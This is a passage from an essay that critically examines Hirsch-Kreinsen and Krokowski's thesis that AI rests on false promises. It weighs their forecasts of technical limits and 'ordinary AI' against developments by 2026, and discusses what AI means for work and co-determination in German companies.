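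They support it in the working paper by pointing to the ambiguity of the term, the determinism of the debate and the neglect of technical limits. Only the last bears directly on whether a promise is false. An ambiguous promise is hard to check, and a determinist may be wrong about how technology spreads but right about what it will be able to do. Whether AI has the limits they describe is a technical question that an analysis of metaphors cannot settle.

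One of their own examples, Frank Rosenblatt's early neural network, shows the problem. When he presented it in 1958, the *New York Times* reported the expectation that such a computer would "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". Neural networks now write, hold conversations, recognise what is in a photograph and help robots to walk, though for decades this must have looked like a false promise. The last two items, reproduction and consciousness, are still unfulfilled or in dispute. The rhetoric of 1958 was certainly exaggerated, but engineers later kept some of the promises it accompanied.

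Hirsch-Kreinsen and Krokowski also quote the innovation researchers Frank Geels and Wim Smit, who hold that promises "do not strive for truth or accuracy" and serve to influence how a technology develops. This description fits the theory of promising technology better than calling the promises false, because a promise that attracts enough money for research can help bring about what it predicts. This doesn't always work, and it failed for expert systems.

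They also object that nobody can test the claims made for AI. In the journal article, they write that AI's supposed extraordinary abilities and its social effects ultimately escape any examination. *Promises and Myths of Artificial Intelligence* quotes the computer scientist Erik Larson: "The story is not testable." This is too strong, and it conflicts with their own account of AI's history. They call the promises of the 1980s exaggerated, which requires that someone could compare those promises with results. Companies did so when they stopped buying. Many claims about ability are even easier to test. A match shows whether a program can beat the Go champion, and a computer can check an AI system's mathematical proof line by line.

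The objection is more convincing for social and economic effects. In a few years, statisticians will know how much German industry produces, but to test the €330 billion forecast they would also need to know how much it would have produced without AI. The promise that AI will help to overcome the climate crisis is even harder to test, because it includes no date or amount.

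## Evidence from use: technical limits, work and the forecast of ordinary AI

A promise can attract support for a technology before anyone uses it, but users eventually find out what the technology can do, which is the subject of Chapter 10 of the book. In Faust's summary, Hirsch-Kreinsen sees problems in applying AI, high technical hurdles and uncertain economic returns. The detailed list of technical limits comes from Hirsch-Kreinsen's 2023 papers with Krokowski. The working paper on "false promises" cites the book (p. 158 f.) for only one of these limits, the scarcity of data.

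Much of the list describes what AI systems could not do in 2023, so it can be compared with what they could do by late 2026.

### Surprises, common sense and explanations

An AI system may work well under standard conditions but fail when something happens that its developers did not foresee. Hirsch-Kreinsen and Krokowski describe this as a lack of robustness in "open worlds". Their example is robotics, where perceiving the world is one of the biggest problems and becomes harder the more actions a robot can perform.

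They add that even small changes to the input can badly impair a machine-learning system, such as an image classifier. Such failures matter in a factory that inspects thousands of parts a day, even if the system is usually right. The two authors also quote a 2023 forecast that in many cases people would have to monitor AI systems for a long time to come, because the behaviour of large models is hard to predict.

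Hirsch-Kreinsen and Krokowski misjudged what language models would learn to do. In 2023 they wrote that there was no way yet to build experience and everyday knowledge into AI systems. In their view, language models could describe patterns and make fairly superficial predictions, but could not explain anything. They saw no significant leaps in these models and expected none. They considered ChatGPT another evolutionary step that applied known methods with more data and computing power.

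By late 2026 this forecast was clearly wrong. AI systems were solving open problems in mathematics, and finding a new proof takes more than describing patterns.

Many small steps have evidently added up to a breakthrough. This progress could still be called evolutionary, since each model built on earlier ones, but Hirsch-Kreinsen and Krokowski used the word to argue that no breakthrough was in sight. Mathematics is a favourable case, though, because a mathematician can write down everything that matters to a problem, which nobody can do for a production line. The results therefore don't show that AI copes with surprises in a factory.

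AI systems also can't give reliable reasons for their decisions. Neural networks learn from examples, so they have no explicit rule that a user could look up. Peter Brödner calls the way developers build them "theorieloses Probieren", trial and error without a theory. Hirsch-Kreinsen and Krokowski doubt that this problem can be solved, and they consider it most serious in medicine, where a doctor may have to decide whether to follow a program's advice on treatment.

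This matters less when people can check the result in another way. Mathematicians can check a proof without knowing how the system found it, but a doctor often can't check a diagnosis in time. AI's success in mathematics therefore does little to answer the objection in cases like diagnosis, where the two authors think it matters most.

### Data, know-how and returns

Companies often have plenty of data, but the data is of poor quality or in a format that a learning system can't use. Industrial processes may also produce only small amounts of very mixed data. Hirsch-Kreinsen and Krokowski acknowledge progress with artificial data from simulations but ask whether a simulation can include every dangerous situation that a self-driving car might meet.

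The scarcity of data is awkward for German AI policy, which relies on industrial niches, because a small, specialised market yields little data.

The working paper argues more generally that calling AI a "key technology" is misleading, because only hardware such as chips and storage is universally usable, while developers may have to write the programs that control it anew for each use. This now looks too strong, since the same general model can write software, summarise a contract and describe a photograph. A company no longer has to start from nothing, but it still needs its own data to find out, for example, which vibrations mean that a machine is about to break down.

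Companies also need to bring together developers, who know the methods, and users, who know the work. Hirsch-Kreinsen and Krokowski call the transfer of knowledge between these groups a permanent social and organisational problem, and they cite a 2021 study that found new forms of cooperation only at an early stage. Better models may help a little, since users can now describe what they want in ordinary language, but users first have to know which parts of their work a developer needs to hear about.

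Even a system that works may not bring economic benefits. Some of the experts consulted by the Bundestag's commission of inquiry expected AI to redistribute profits and market shares without raising productivity across the economy. Individual companies could still make large gains, so their success stories can't refute this forecast.

### Was machine learning a wrong turn?

The experts interviewed in 2021 and 2022 thought it was a wrong turn ("Irrweg") to equate AI with machine learning, as is commonly done. Wolfgang Wahlster had already argued in 2020 that German AI strategy should give up its "somewhat one-sided" emphasis on learning from large amounts of data. He wanted to combine machine learning with modern symbolic methods.

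This was mostly wrong about where progress would come from. Much of the later progress came from large language models, which are a form of machine learning and rely on the same huge amounts of data and computing power that had disappointed the experts. But the experts were right that learning alone does not make a result trustworthy. For some of the AI proofs of 2026, a separate program checks every step by fixed logical rules. This combines learning with symbolic methods, although the learning system makes the discovery.

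Most, but by no means all, of the experts also considered the expectations attached to *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) exaggerated and unrealistic. The journal article describes AGI as a general, human-like machine intelligence with everyday consciousness and emotions, which its supporters expect in the foreseeable future. This description combines general ability with consciousness, but a machine might solve most intellectual problems without being conscious. The results of 2026 weaken the experts' doubts about general ability but not their doubts about consciousness, because no mathematical result can show whether a machine feels anything.

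### Breakthrough, winter or ordinary AI

Hirsch-Kreinsen presented three possible futures for AI at a public event in Hannover on 15 February 2024. According to the Friedrich Ebert Foundation's report of the evening, one was a complete breakthrough into an "age of singularity", in which machines would far surpass human intelligence, and another was a new AI winter after many disappointments. The third, which he considered realistic, was that AI would become ordinary (*Veralltäglichung*).

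The journal article cites two representatives of the Plattform Lernende Systeme who wrote in 2019 of a "golden age" of AI, with vast knowledge at the click of a mouse, self-driving vehicles and medical treatment adapted to each patient. It also cites sceptics who thought that people were overestimating the technology again, as they had before earlier AI winters.

Hirsch-Kreinsen, as Faust reports, expects developers to combine different methods and useful applications to emerge step by step. The journal article gives predictive maintenance (repairing machines before they fail), surgical assistance and traffic control as examples. AI would increasingly merge with companies' existing digital systems.

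Hirsch-Kreinsen rejects the idea of a breakthrough mainly because of AI's technical limits. He also reminded the audience in Hannover that earlier "disruptive" changes had not happened so abruptly. He and Krokowski thought a new AI winter was unlikely because governments would stay interested in AI to keep up with other countries and to deal with environmental problems. The experts' observation that people already used AI every day supported this view.

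So far he has been right about the winter, but his timing looks worse. He and the other two speakers in Hannover agreed that AI was at a peak and that normalisation would follow. Companies have since committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing capacity, and the largest mathematical results came more than two years after they spoke.

The forecast is also hard to test because "ordinary" could mean either that people get used to AI or that its effects remain modest and gradual. The first meaning is compatible with enormous effects. Electricity is ordinary in this sense, and it changed almost every kind of work. Hirsch-Kreinsen seems to mean both, but the technical limits he describes support only the second meaning, and some of those limits have weakened.

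This forecast is also in tension with the theory of promises. In the working paper, Hirsch-Kreinsen and Krokowski describe becoming ordinary as a danger to the myth of the intelligent machine, since people may stop finding a widely used technology mysterious. Yet they also expect the promise to be renewed repeatedly. Both could happen if people stop thinking of familiar applications as AI and attach their hopes to whatever comes next. For example, the journal article counts spam filters and machine translation among AI's successes, but they excite few people now.

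### Who decides what AI does to work?

Hirsch-Kreinsen's *Ausgewählte Publikationen* (2024) lists a 1984 book on computerised production control in engineering companies and a 2013 newspaper article whose title calls the factory without people an illusion. In Hannover he took a similar view of AI, saying that there is no "good" or "bad" AI and that how people use it is decisive. This follows from his rejection of technological determinism. If a technology does not determine how it is used, the same system can affect employees differently in two companies.

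Much of the evening's discussion of work came from the other two speakers. Christina Schildmann of the Hans Böckler Foundation, which is close to the trade unions, said that AI always has both benefits and drawbacks and is only as good as its data. She gave the example of hiring, where a program may sort applicants by social or ethnic characteristics. Detlef Gerst of the metalworkers' union IG Metall questioned whether words like "intelligence" and "learning" suit the technology. He saw AI mainly as further automation, and said that German law therefore gives works councils, the elected representatives of a company's employees, a right of co-determination. Schildmann wanted works councils to have a kind of instruction manual for AI so that they could use this right.

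According to the report, the panel as a whole expected AI to enter companies gradually, both from above through management and from below through employees. The speakers also thought that technology could not take over the "informal level" of work, which matters greatly to the work's success. This level presumably includes knowing which colleague to ask when a delivery is late. It is a good reason to doubt forecasts that treat a job as a list of separate tasks, but the speakers offered no evidence of how much work depends on it.

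Co-determination also becomes harder if employees bring in AI themselves. A works council can negotiate over a system that management plans to buy, but it may not know that many employees already use a chatbot. It also represents only current employees, so it can do little for applicants the company doesn't hire because it uses AI instead.

Employee representatives can act as a check on the promise of AI, but promoters also try to win them over. Humanistische Union's *Intelligente Roboter und die Humanisierung von Arbeit* applies Hirsch-Kreinsen's concept of promising technology to robots that are supposed to work side by side with people. The promise of more humane work and twice the productivity appeals to both companies and employee representatives. In factories, the study found only small, pared-down installations with little autonomy or intelligence. This fits Hirsch-Kreinsen's account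 of the gap between promise and use, though early installations are weak evidence of what later robots can do.

Many people in the field think that how AI is introduced determines its effects. VBG (2026), a German accident insurer, argues that designing AI around people and their work determines whether it helps or burdens them, and does not slow technical progress. However, Giering (2022) found that reliable studies of AI in companies lagged well behind the confident forecasts, some of which rested on questionable calculations. DGB's *KI in der Arbeitswelt* (2026), a special issue from the German trade union confederation, still calls reliable studies of the effects on employees rare. It also says that AI is now used in German companies, that its introduction is often still problematic, and that co-determination needs new rules. The unions have an interest in that last conclusion, and without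 comparisons between companies with strong and weak works councils, nobody can say how much difference co-determination makes.

### Which tasks suit AI?

The speakers in Hannover thought that a new technology has to be useful to people and fit with what a company already uses. They therefore expected AI to handle steps that are easy to express mathematically, for example in quality control. They thought continental European law, which depends on general terms without a precise definition, was a poor fit for AI.

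This distinction is less clear for language models, which work with imprecise words all the time. A model can draft a legal letter without an exact definition of "good faith", though someone still has to decide whether the draft is right.

In their working paper, Hirsch-Kreinsen and Krokowski also write that scientific papers, news stories and school essays follow different rules, which ChatGPT seemed to them to imitate well only at first sight. They quote a comparison of the program to a fortune-teller who hides the actual prediction among obvious truths and leaves the customer to separate fact from fiction. If that is right, a company needs someone who knows the subject to check the text, which takes up some of the time the program saves.

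### Can AI be powerful and still spread slowly?

Hirsch-Kreinsen expects gradual change partly because of AI's technical weakness, but his objection to determinism also supports this expectation. If economic, social and political factors determine how far users exploit what a technology can do, even a powerful system may spread slowly, because companies need time to reorganise work, train employees and decide who is responsible for mistakes.

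This is a stronger basis for the forecast of ordinary AI because a new mathematical proof does not count against it. It also fits the DGB's observation that German companies already use AI but often have trouble introducing it.

But this argument concerns only the speed of change. If AI keeps improving, slow change in each company could still add up to much more than a series of useful, unspectacular applications. The argument also explains slow change without referring to promises, so even if AI did spread slowly, that would not confirm the book's main thesis.

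Organisations may not keep slowing AI's effects as much, either. If people can't check an AI system's work fast enough, companies have a good reason to let AI do more of the checking. New companies can also organise their work around AI from the start, without changing old routines. How long AI's effects remain gradual may then depend on how much of this work people are willing to hand over, a social question of the kind Hirsch-Kreinsen wants researchers to ask.
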